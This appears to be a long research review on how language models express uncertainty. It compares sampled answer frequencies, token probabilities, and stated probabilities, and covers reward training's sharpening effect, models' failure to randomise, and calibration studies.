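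The blog post *Probability matching and Kelly betting* (Reasonable Deviations, 2022) defends sampling from the perspective of a population and compares it to the Kelly criterion, a betting strategy. For example, suppose each member of a species prepares for a wet or a dry year, and only those that prepare correctly reproduce. If every animal prepares for the more likely weather, the species dies out in the first year of the other weather. If a share r prepares for the more likely weather, which occurs with probability q, the long-run growth rate is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r) plus a constant. The variable part is the log score with its sign reversed, so the best share is again r = q. The argument requires that gains and losses multiply over time and that a whole population is exposed to the same event, and neither condition holds when someone asks a model one question about one meeting.

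### What people do

People often choose options in proportion to their probabilities of paying off, even when this costs them money, a habit called *probability matching*. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two responses, one of which pays off more often. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) write in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* that rational choice theory requires people to settle eventually on the better response, but that earlier researchers had commonly seen them match the payoff probabilities instead. However, Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, surveyed experiments with repeated choices between two options and noted conflicting views about what the term means and whether the data are valid.

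Rubinstein (2002) found a similar pattern in a task that involved no learning over time. Students guessed the colours of five cards, each in a separate envelope, and each correct guess could win a prize. The best policy was to guess green, the most likely colour, for all five. Only 42% of one class of 50 and 38% of another class of 74 did so. Many others diversified, for instance by guessing green twice and each of the other three colours once.

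One explanation for probability matching is that people look for patterns even in random sequences. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, report that people in earlier studies chose the likelier option more often when a second task distracted them, presumably because it interrupted their search for patterns. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* proposes that people form a quick expectation, such as three green lights in the next four trials, and use it instead of answering the harder question of how to guess. Neither account implies that people match because they have concluded it is the better policy.

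These findings are relevant to how often the writers a base model imitates vary their predictions instead of giving their best guess. But a commentator on the central bank usually makes one prediction about one meeting, and so has much less opportunity for matching than someone making a long series of bets.

### How reward training moves the output toward the mode

Reward training can produce a much sharper distribution than imitation. Suppose the developer trains a model on many questions like the one about March, each with a 70% chance of a cut, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. On average "cut" earns 0.7 and "no cut" earns 0.3. The usual objective, as Aboulalaâ sets it out, is to maximise

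expected reward − β · D(output distribution ‖ starting distribution)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the starting one, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. Let s be the starting probability of "cut" and p its probability after training. The objective is then

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) − β[p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))]

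Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + (0.7 − 0.3)/β

This is a maximum, because the second derivative, −β/(p(1 − p)), is negative. Training multiplies the starting odds of "cut" by exp(0.4/β). If a model starts with a probability of 0.7 for "cut" and trains with β = 0.1, the new odds are (7/3) × e⁴, or about 127 to 1, which is an output probability of about 0.99. With any number of possible answers, the optimal probability of each is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

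This calculation changes neither the chance of a cut nor the model's estimate of it. The expected reward for answering "cut" is 0.7 because the chance of a cut is 0.7, and the output rises to 0.99 because "cut" is the better answer. How far the output rises depends on β. With β = 1, it would reach only 0.78, while with β = 0.01 it would be indistinguishable from 1. Someone who sees 0.99 can't recover the 70% without knowing β and the starting distribution.

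The derivation above applies to one common objective, not to every procedure that involves rewards. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, and many rewards measure what graders like instead of which predictions come true. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* shows that other rules for learning by reinforcement can end in probability matching, and that if the learning is slow enough, the underlying choice probabilities match as well.

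The developer could also have the model write a probability and reward it using the Brier score. The best reply would then be "70%", so the same pressure toward the best reply would make the model more likely to write its actual belief.

### Is a concentrated output overconfident?

An evaluator who treats the 0.99 as a confidence and finds that such answers are right 70% of the time would normally call the model overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error. In their view, there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree, because the 0.99 is how often the model should give this answer and the 70% is how likely the answer is to be correct.

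They illustrate this by asking when the economist Mark Bils was born. One model replies "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If both answer as accurately as they can and have no better candidate, both should give that date every time. Readers can then judge how likely the date is to be right from the hedge, but not from how often a model gives the date. Their remedy is second-order prediction, in which a model has to report a probability, because it is accurate when it reports its own.

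The preprint allows an exception for a separately trained probability estimator, but the conference abstract, *Position*, calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". That seems too strong, because Wagner and Abend themselves show that completion probabilities match event probabilities when writers see the outcomes and report them faithfully.

Aboulalaâ agrees that a token probability of 0.7 estimates how often a token occurs and is not a degree of belief in a statement, but he rejects another part of this argument. He calls post-trained models overconfident because the probabilities they announce are higher than the fraction of the time they are correct. Whether this is a real disagreement depends on what "announce" means, because a model that outputs "cut" with probability 0.99 has announced a 99% chance only if someone has agreed to read its outputs that way.

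Many researchers do read them that way. The birth-date question comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Gemini models answer factual questions, then sampled 20 more answers to each. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of the 20 that didn't contradict it, and compared this with how decisively the original answer was worded, as judged by another model. On their main score, 1 is perfect and a model that always answers decisively gets about 0.5. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and at most 0.70 when told to express uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the models convey their uncertainty poorly.

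Wagner and Abend's objection to this measure is strong when a model's samples agree. If a model is 70% sure of a date and sensibly gives it in all 20 samples, its measured confidence is 1, and an honest "I'm not sure" counts as unnecessary hedging. Agreement between samples is therefore poor evidence of certainty. The objection is weaker when the 20 answers contradict each other, because a model that names only its best guess would have to be nearly indifferent between them. Disagreement is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, and a decisive tone is still misleading in these cases, of which Yona and colleagues found many.

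*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also applies calibration to what a model generates. It proves that a calibrated model must produce false statements at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions. Aboulalaâ summarises this rate as of the order of the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) restates it, under certain regularity assumptions, as roughly the *missing mass*, the probability of facts that the training text does not contain. Intuitively, a calibrated model must leave some probability for facts absent from its training text, but it can't distinguish them from false statements that are also absent.

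Wagner and Abend object that the theorem presupposes that generation ought to be calibrated. Their objection affects the lesson one draws from the theorem but not the proof, which shows only what follows if generation is calibrated. A model that gives only its best-supported answers, or says that it doesn't know, need not be calibrated and so need not make false statements at the rate the theorem implies. The theorem could even support Wagner and Abend's position.

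### Objections to the category-error thesis

Phrasing a prompt as a question does not always concentrate a model's outputs on one answer. Wagner and Abend say that this phrasing directs a model toward prediction, for which it may be optimal to put all the probability on one answer. But when Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models questions with worked examples, the models' sampled frequencies were well calibrated. Wagner and Abend also list a paper by Kadavath and colleagues among those whose general finding is poor calibration, although it found good calibration on multiple-choice questions.

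One can reconcile these results with the theory by considering whether the people who wrote the answers knew them. Quiz writers usually do, while commentators on next month's rate decision have to guess. So the thesis is strongest for predictions of unknown events and for post-trained models, and considerably weaker for base models answering factual questions.

Concentration can also have other causes. Wagner and Abend take the common finding of overconfidence as evidence for their framework, but a post-trained model can be overconfident in the ordinary sense. If it wrongly believed a cut to be 99% likely, it would produce the same output of 0.99. To distinguish the two explanations, we would at least need some other evidence of what the model believes.

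Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) offered a different cause in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF models were worse at predicting text in every dataset tested, including chat data, and further training on those datasets did not close the gap. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models gave their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. But on text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly more uncertain than the base models.

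Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to make its own future text predictable to write a long, coherent reply. When they sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, the trained models often repeated the same long phrases in the same order, as though filling in an outline. This could explain why a model opens most of its replies about the central bank the same way. It is a less natural explanation for a one-word answer, which requires no planning.

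The models in that study are now old, and reinforcement learning need not reduce a model's predictive ability as it did theirs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to commands, and accuracy on recorded tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Accuracy counts correct answers, so we cannot infer from this improvement whether the output probabilities became better or worse calibrated.

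### Coins, dice and other known chances

Games of chance allow a cleaner test because the correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", and told them to respond only with the result. A second set of prompts specified that the coin was fair or that the choice should be random. The researchers drew five answers to each prompt and averaged the token probabilities. The table shows the results from the second set for three of the games.

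| Game | Most frequent answer | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Six-sided die | 4 | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Scissors | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.978 |

Every answer was a valid outcome of its game, and both models could give the correct odds when they discussed the games. This supports Wagner and Abend's central distinction, since a model can state that heads has a 50% chance and still output "heads" with a probability close to 1. However, the evidence about the stated odds consists of example conversations, and five answers per prompt is a small sample. DeepSeek's average probability for the die without the word "fair" is also puzzling. It was only 0.3, but the model answered "4" all five times, which would happen about once in 400 attempts if 0.3 were the probability of a 4 on each draw.

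The coin result is harder to explain by training that rewards correct predictions. Heads and tails would each earn an expected reward of 0.5, and in the formula above equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged, so a model that started at 0.5 would stay there. Right-or-wrong marking neither penalises nor favours naming heads every time, so the preference must come from somewhere else. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues that found models are generally biased toward heads, even when the prompt says the coin is fair.

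Predictable answers are a bigger problem in rock, paper, scissors, because an opponent can exploit them. A player who knew that DeepSeek would throw scissors 98% of the time could nearly always win by throwing rock. A model that concentrates on one answer fails the task in this game and when asked to simulate a coin toss, whether or not that should be called overconfidence.

### A sharpened probability can still rank forecasts

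Even if 0.99 is not the chance of a cut, it may still contain useful information about that chance. Suppose a model has correct beliefs, starts with output probabilities equal to them and goes through the reward training above with β = 0.1. Different beliefs then lead to these outputs:

| Belief that the bank will cut | Output probability of "cut" | Chance that 20 samples all say "cut" |
|---|---|---|
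| 0.55 | 0.769 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 18% |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 86% |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 99.9% |

Training preserves the order of the beliefs, so the AUROC would be as good as before. Someone with enough settled questions could also estimate how often events happen at each level of output probability and convert 0.992 back to about 0.7. Wagner and Abend's thesis rules out reading the number directly as the chance of a cut, but not correcting it in this way.

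In practice the correction may be fragile. It relies on training having sharpened the answer probabilities in the same way for all questions, and it could stop working if the model or prompt changes. It also requires precise token probabilities. Someone who can only sample 20 answers would nearly always get the same answer all 20 times whether the model's belief was 0.8 or 0.9, and so could not tell the two apart.

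## What does the frequency of sampled answers measure?

In the central-bank example, 19 out of 20 answers, or 95%, were "Yes." Which probability this share represents depends on how the answers were obtained. Researchers use "sampling" for three different procedures.

| Procedure | What the share of "Yes" answers estimates |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question and count the immediate answers | The probability that the model answers "Yes" to this prompt |
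| Have the model write many reasoning chains and count their verdicts | The share of the model's possible reasoning chains that end in "Yes" |
| Tell the model to answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.7 | How closely the model follows the instruction |

When a prompt tells a model to draw its answer at random with a probability of 0.7, the model isn't making a forecast, because the 0.7 comes from the prompt rather than from what the model knows about the central bank. The sampled answers do show whether the model can turn a probability into a frequency.

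### The error in a sampled frequency

Let p be the probability that the model answers "Yes", counting every wording of that answer. If n answers come from separate conversations with the same prompt and settings, the share of "Yes" answers varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers "Yes" with probability p, the standard error of the frequency across n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7, this is about 0.10 for 20 samples and 0.05 for 100. With 20 samples, the model would nearly always answer "Yes" between 10 and 18 times, giving a frequency anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The formula is unreliable near 0 and 1. If all 20 answers are "Yes", it gives an error of zero, but a model with p = 0.86 would produce 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

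Even when p is exactly right, this noise worsens the expected Brier score by p(1 − p) / n, which is at most 0.025 with ten samples. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the Brier scores of GPT-5's sampled and stated forecasts differ by 0.074, so sampling noise can explain at most about a third of the gap.

Taking more samples brings the share of "Yes" answers closer to p, but not to the chance of a rate cut. If a model always gives its best guess and its estimate of that chance varies between 0.51 and 0.55 from sample to sample, all 20 answers will be "Yes", even though every estimate is close to one half. The count measures only how often the model's estimate is above one half.

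### Counting the verdicts of reasoning chains

*Self-consistency* is a method in which a model writes several reasoning chains for the same question and the most common verdict becomes the answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to improve accuracy. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) also uses it to measure confidence, by taking the share of the K chains that reach a given verdict. This share approximates a sum over every chain z that the model could write in response to a prompt x:

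p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

After a chain that supports a cut, the model will almost certainly answer "Yes", so the last factor is usually close to 0 or 1. If 70% of chains support a cut, the token probability of "Yes" may be 0.99 at the end of those chains and 0.01 at the end of the rest. Any single chain would then show near certainty, and finding the 70% would require counting answers across many chains. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that confidence in the final answer was as high in samples that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed, which fits this pattern. The paper infers that the variation lies in which chain a model happens to write, but it did not measure this directly.

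Whether agreement between samples predicts a correct answer seems to depend heavily on the questions. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists calibration as one of self-consistency's main advantages and reports that its own variant was well calibrated on a set of math problems. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement was positively correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 settings, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested small models on hard science problems. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model.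 The Llama model was more accurate when its samples agreed less.

More chains do not help when a model's most likely answer is wrong. With two possible answers, a model that answers a question correctly 40% of the time will produce a correct majority in only 32% of sets of five chains, and larger sets do worse. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes an earlier finding that majority votes can become less accurate with more calls, because a task mixes easy questions with hard ones. Twenty chains about the March meeting would also probably share more mistakes than 20 independent forecasters would, since one model writes all of them from the same information.

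Another reason for caution is that Nakkiran and colleagues found reliable calibration only in base models that answered without a reasoning chain. Counting how often sampled chains reach each answer can still give good results on particular tasks, as it did in mathematics, but their theory gives no reason to expect this.

### Can a model answer "Yes" 70% of the time?

If a model could answer "Yes" 70% of the time when it believed an event was 70% likely, we could tell it to do so and estimate its belief by counting the answers. Several groups have tested this ability separately by stating the probability in the prompt, so that any error must come from how the model draws its answers.

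Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, compared how well a language model recognises a distribution with how well it samples from one. They used Python to generate sets of 100 coin flips for each of 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, and asked a post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whether each set came from a coin with a given probability. The model usually answered correctly. They then had it generate the flips itself, one call at a time, and judged those sets in the same way. Except at probabilities of 0 and 1, its flips rarely passed as draws from the intended coin, and they contained too many 1s.

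The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Across 101 target probabilities, the frequency of 1s differed from the target by 0.25 on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. A model that always returned the more likely digit would have the same average error. The best of four phrasings, which gave the probabilities of both digits, reduced the error to 0.12.

Some models almost always return whichever answer they were told to return more often. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to return "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, using 100 separate calls for each value of p. In every model, the frequency of "1" jumped from near zero to near 100% around p = 0.5. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "1" in 2% of its calls.

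A target of 70%, as in our example, gives similar results. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o choose "A" with a probability of 0.7 and "B" with 0.3, and it chose "A" in all 200 calls. With the probabilities swapped, its answer moved to "B", so it was reading the numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. One was a coin with a 0.7 chance of a 1, on which seven models were off by about 0.3, roughly the error of a model that always answers "1". Ten models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions, and the eleventh passed only on the coin. (With 1,000 samples the test can reject even small deviations, so the sizes of the errors are more informative than the number of failures.)

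Models also fail to answer in the right proportions when they work out the probability themselves, which is closer to forecasting. Yang and Zhang asked models to assign a fragment of genetic material that matched two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, and the final totals had to reflect the true proportions. All five models tested reasoned correctly that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never did. Someone counting their answers would have concluded that they gave gene A almost no chance.

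### Base and post-trained models

Post-training makes this problem worse. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning switched off and read the token probabilities. Each digit should get 10%. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version put 66% on one digit and 31% on another.

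Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on five target distributions, with 200 calls for each. They measured the error by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With two possible answers, it is the difference between the target share and the observed share of either answer.

| Model | Average error, base | Average error, tuned | Error on the 70/30 target, base | Error on the 70/30 target, tuned |
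|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The tuned Llama did very well on the 70/30 target but was off by 0.41 on a fair coin, giving one side about 91% of the time. One accurate frequency is therefore weak evidence that a model can sample correctly in general. The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on the two targets with five unequal outcomes.

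To find out which stage of training was responsible, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from each stage. The average error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training on ordinary text and code did not raise the error. A coding version of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model. Instruction tuning seems to be enough to cause the effect, because Mistral's developers describe their model as having had no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

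### Reasoning on and off

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that reasoning mostly made models' answers more predictable, even though the task required them to vary. Six models had to choose between two letters, picking one with a given probability, in a fresh conversation each time. The test used nine probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 954 of 960 replies. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in only 46 after reasoning. Its immediate answers were still not accurate draws. The instruction gave one letter by name with its probability and called the other "the other letter", and Nemotron favoured the named letter even when its probability was 0.01. Qwen3.8's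 average error rose from 9.1 percentage points without reasoning to 18.4 with it.

Switching reasoning off does not fix the problem. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3, with reasoning off, always answered 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Xiao and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning from 0 to 500 words and found no consistent benefit across models.

A model can follow a correct procedure in its reasoning chain and still give answers at the wrong frequencies. To answer "A" 70% of the time, it could make up a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "A" if the number is below 0.7. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for such numbers, the numbers averaged about 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If they follow a bell curve, about 91% of them fall below 0.7, so the model would still answer "A" far too often.

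Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, the matching player chooses each option half the time, however large its own prizes are, because that mixture makes the opponent's two options equally good. When one of the matching player's prizes was eight times the base amount, the reasoning models chose that option 95% to 99.7% of the time. Human players in the original 2001 experiment chose it 96% of the time. Many of the replies Foster read included a correct account of the equilibrium but still ended with an argument for a single choice. One Gemma 4 reply included the remark that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, followed by "But since I have to pick one".

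Combining replies to several prompts can mislead, as it does in the same game. When the prizes made the two options equivalent, Gemma 4 as the matching player chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each option was listed first in half of the prompts, so each was chosen exactly 50% of the time, even though the model was not randomising. Likewise, someone who rephrases the question about the March meeting 20 times and gets 14 "Yes" answers may have measured the effect of the wording instead of a 70% belief.

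### Lists of answers and outside randomness

Frequencies usually come closer to the target when a model writes many draws in one reply, because the earlier answers are in its context and later ones can compensate for them. When models in Zhao and colleagues' test listed 1,000 flips of the 70% coin, the error ranged from almost zero to 0.16. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers per call, the first still followed the step pattern, but the second often corrected for it.

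Such lists are too regular to be independent draws. Foster had models make ten 50/50 decisions in a row, with their previous choices included in the context. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas chance would produce about 12. The standard error given earlier therefore doesn't apply to a list.

We also can't infer token probabilities from the frequency of an answer in a list. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, had models write long lists in which the number 2 should appear 70% of the time. Some models, including Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, gave one number a probability close to 1 at nearly every step, and the lists varied because the favored number changed. Others, such as Mistral Small, gave probabilities closer to the target at each step. The two groups differed much less in their overall frequencies than in their token probabilities.

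Models do much better with an outside source of randomness. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Their average errors in the letter task fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. But in the game, some models often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal.

Xiao and colleagues supplied randomness differently, by adapting a standard technique called *rejection sampling*. A program flips a fair coin, and the model only decides whether to accept the result. For a target of 70% ones, it should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with probability 3/7, or about 43%. The share of ones among the accepted flips is then 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7. The model still has to make a random decision, but mistakes matter less. If it accepts 53% of the zeros instead of 43%, the share of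 ones falls only to 65%. For Llama 3.1, the average error over the four phrasings fell from about 0.20 to 0.06.

### Describing a distribution instead of drawing from it

Models can often state a distribution that they cannot sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities instead of drawing one answer at a time, its average error on five targets fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This improvement is unsurprising, because the prompt already contained the target and the model only had to repeat it.

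A better test requires the model to supply the distribution from its own knowledge. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, had answered questions about politics, values and books. It compared three readouts: the token probabilities of the answer options, a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and a stated percentage for each option. The table gives each readout's average total variation distance from the real answers for three of the models.

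| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363, so the raw token probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess. They still contained some information, since flattening GPT-4's token probabilities reduced its error from 0.550 to 0.273. The small sample of 30 answers also put the sequences at a disadvantage, since even 30 draws from the real distribution would have been off by 0.115 on average.

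Jang and colleagues found a similar gap on 100 survey questions. When they asked GPT-4o once for the distribution of answers, the error was 0.22. When they had it answer as each of 100 simulated people and counted the answers, the error was 0.46. They also put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were the same. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the questions reduced the simulated survey's error by 21%.

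These targets are shares of human opinion, not chances of events, but the experiments suggest that a post-trained model's stated numbers can contain knowledge missing from the frequency of its answers.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes use of this. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several possible responses with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. The main aim is to get varied responses, such as different jokes about coffee. The evidence that it increases variety is mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that ask for many answers at once, with and without probabilities. For GPT-4o, with up to 100 answers per question, asking for probabilities lowered the coverage of possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% under one prompt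 and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% under another.

For the March meeting, the method would have the model write something like "cut, 0.7; no cut, 0.3". Sampling from those two probabilities would produce "cut" 70% of the time, but a forecaster has no reason to sample, because the model has already written the probability.

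## What does a stated probability report?

When a question asks for the probability of a rate cut, the best reply from a model with a belief of 70% is "70%". Wagner and Abend recommend second-order prediction because a model can then give the same best reply in every sample and still express its uncertainty.

This argument shows which answer would be best, but not that models give it. A model will learn to state its own belief only if training rewards doing so, and the most obvious ways of training a model to write probabilities do not.

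### Nobody can mark a single probability

An examiner can mark the answer "Paris" right or wrong, but nobody can check a 70% forecast of a rate cut against the true probability. By April the developer knows only whether the bank cut its rate, and so has no correct probability to put in a training example.

One option is to have the model imitate the probabilities that people write, but those reflect what people know, and a model's strengths and weaknesses are different. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in 2022, note that it outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at multiplying three small numbers. A model that copied human confidence would therefore give probabilities that were too low for its security answers and too high for its arithmetic.

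Another option is to use the outcome as the label, so the example answer is "100%" if the bank cut and "0%" if it didn't. If the chance of a cut is 70%, the best model under the usual training penalty would write "100%" 70% of the time and "0%" the rest. Its token probabilities would contain the right forecast, but a user would see only one sampled outcome stated as certain, which is a poor forecast.

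The remaining option is to have the model write a number and reward it with a proper score once the outcome is known, so that stating its belief maximizes its expected reward. But the incentive is weak near the optimum. Under the Brier score, writing p instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by only (p − 0.7)². In the earlier calculation, with a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from the starting probabilities, a right-or-wrong reward multiplied the odds of "cut" by e⁴, or about 55. With the same β, a Brier reward multiplies the odds of writing "70%" instead of "50%" by only e^(0.04/0.1), or about 1.5, and the odds of "70%" instead of "65%" by about 1.03. If β is 0.005, the two factors are about 3,000 and 1.65. Such training can therefore correct large errors long before it changes a tendency to write "65%" instead of "70%".

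### Early tests on factual questions

Lin and colleagues did not use a reward of this kind. They gave GPT-3 elementary mathematics problems and had it write an answer followed by a confidence, such as "90%" or "high". One of them explained in a comment that scoring the written number against the outcome would have required reinforcement learning. Instead, they labeled each problem with the share of problems of its type that GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 solved 40% of one type, the correct confidence for every problem of that type was 40%.

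GPT-3 was poorly calibrated before this training and reasonably well calibrated afterwards. On types of question it had not trained on, it was moderately well calibrated. Lin and colleagues also found that it was not just converting its token probabilities into words. But labels of this kind are averages, like a forecast that gives every central bank meeting the same chance of a rate cut. When a reader asked about forecasting, one of the researchers guessed that training on simple mathematics wouldn't help.

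A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested in *Just Ask for Calibration* whether post-trained models could state good probabilities without special training. They asked five models about 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions designed to attract popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). One readout was the frequency of the most common answer over ten samples. For another, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct. For a third, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. The table shows the calibration errors of two of the models.

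| Model and questions | Frequency over 10 samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated numbers were better calibrated on all three sets. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated numbers were better calibrated only on trivia. Asking for several guesses helped most on the harder sets, presumably because a model that has just written three alternatives is less likely to give 95% to the first. Reasoning before answering did not improve the stated numbers.

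Tian and colleagues also rescaled each set of confidences with a single fitted parameter and compared Brier scores (lower is better). On trivia, the sampled frequencies then scored better than the confidences stated with a single guess, at 0.077 compared with 0.084 for GPT-4 and 0.117 compared with 0.160 for Claude 1. The frequencies seem to have contained at least as much information on trivia, but in a form that needed more correction. On TruthfulQA, the stated confidences remained clearly better, at 0.227 compared with 0.362 for GPT-4. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in nearly every sample and still give it a lower probability when asked.

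*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found models overconfident when they state their confidence. This finding is often cited for the opposite verdict, but it is compatible with Tian and colleagues' result. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than sampled frequency, and an overconfident number can be better than a still more overconfident one. GPT-4's error of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is bad by any ordinary standard. Sampled frequency was also a weak baseline if Wagner and Abend are right about it.

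### Does the number predict correctness or commitment?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. In the first stage of his experiment, a model answers a benchmark question and then rates its confidence with either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. It does not yet know about the second stage, when it sees its answer again and either commits to it or abstains. If it commits, a fictitious user receives the answer; if it abstains, the user receives "I don't know".

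Kumaran calculates two AUROCs for the same confidence rating. One measures how well the rating separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the other measures how well it separates committed answers from withheld ones. He calls the difference the decision–truth gap. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment was higher by an average of 0.16. The gap was close to zero for the calibrated token probabilities of the answers.

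A gap like this can arise even if the ratings are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.6, is right on 80% and 60% of them respectively, and commits only to the answers rated 0.8. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only about 0.62. The gap of 0.38 arises entirely because the model's confidence determines which answers it commits to but only partly predicts which are correct.

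To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each phrase rating that was predictable from the token probabilities. In models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activations from immediately after it answered, before the second stage began. They predicted whether the model would commit (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether it was correct (0.66). Shifting the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

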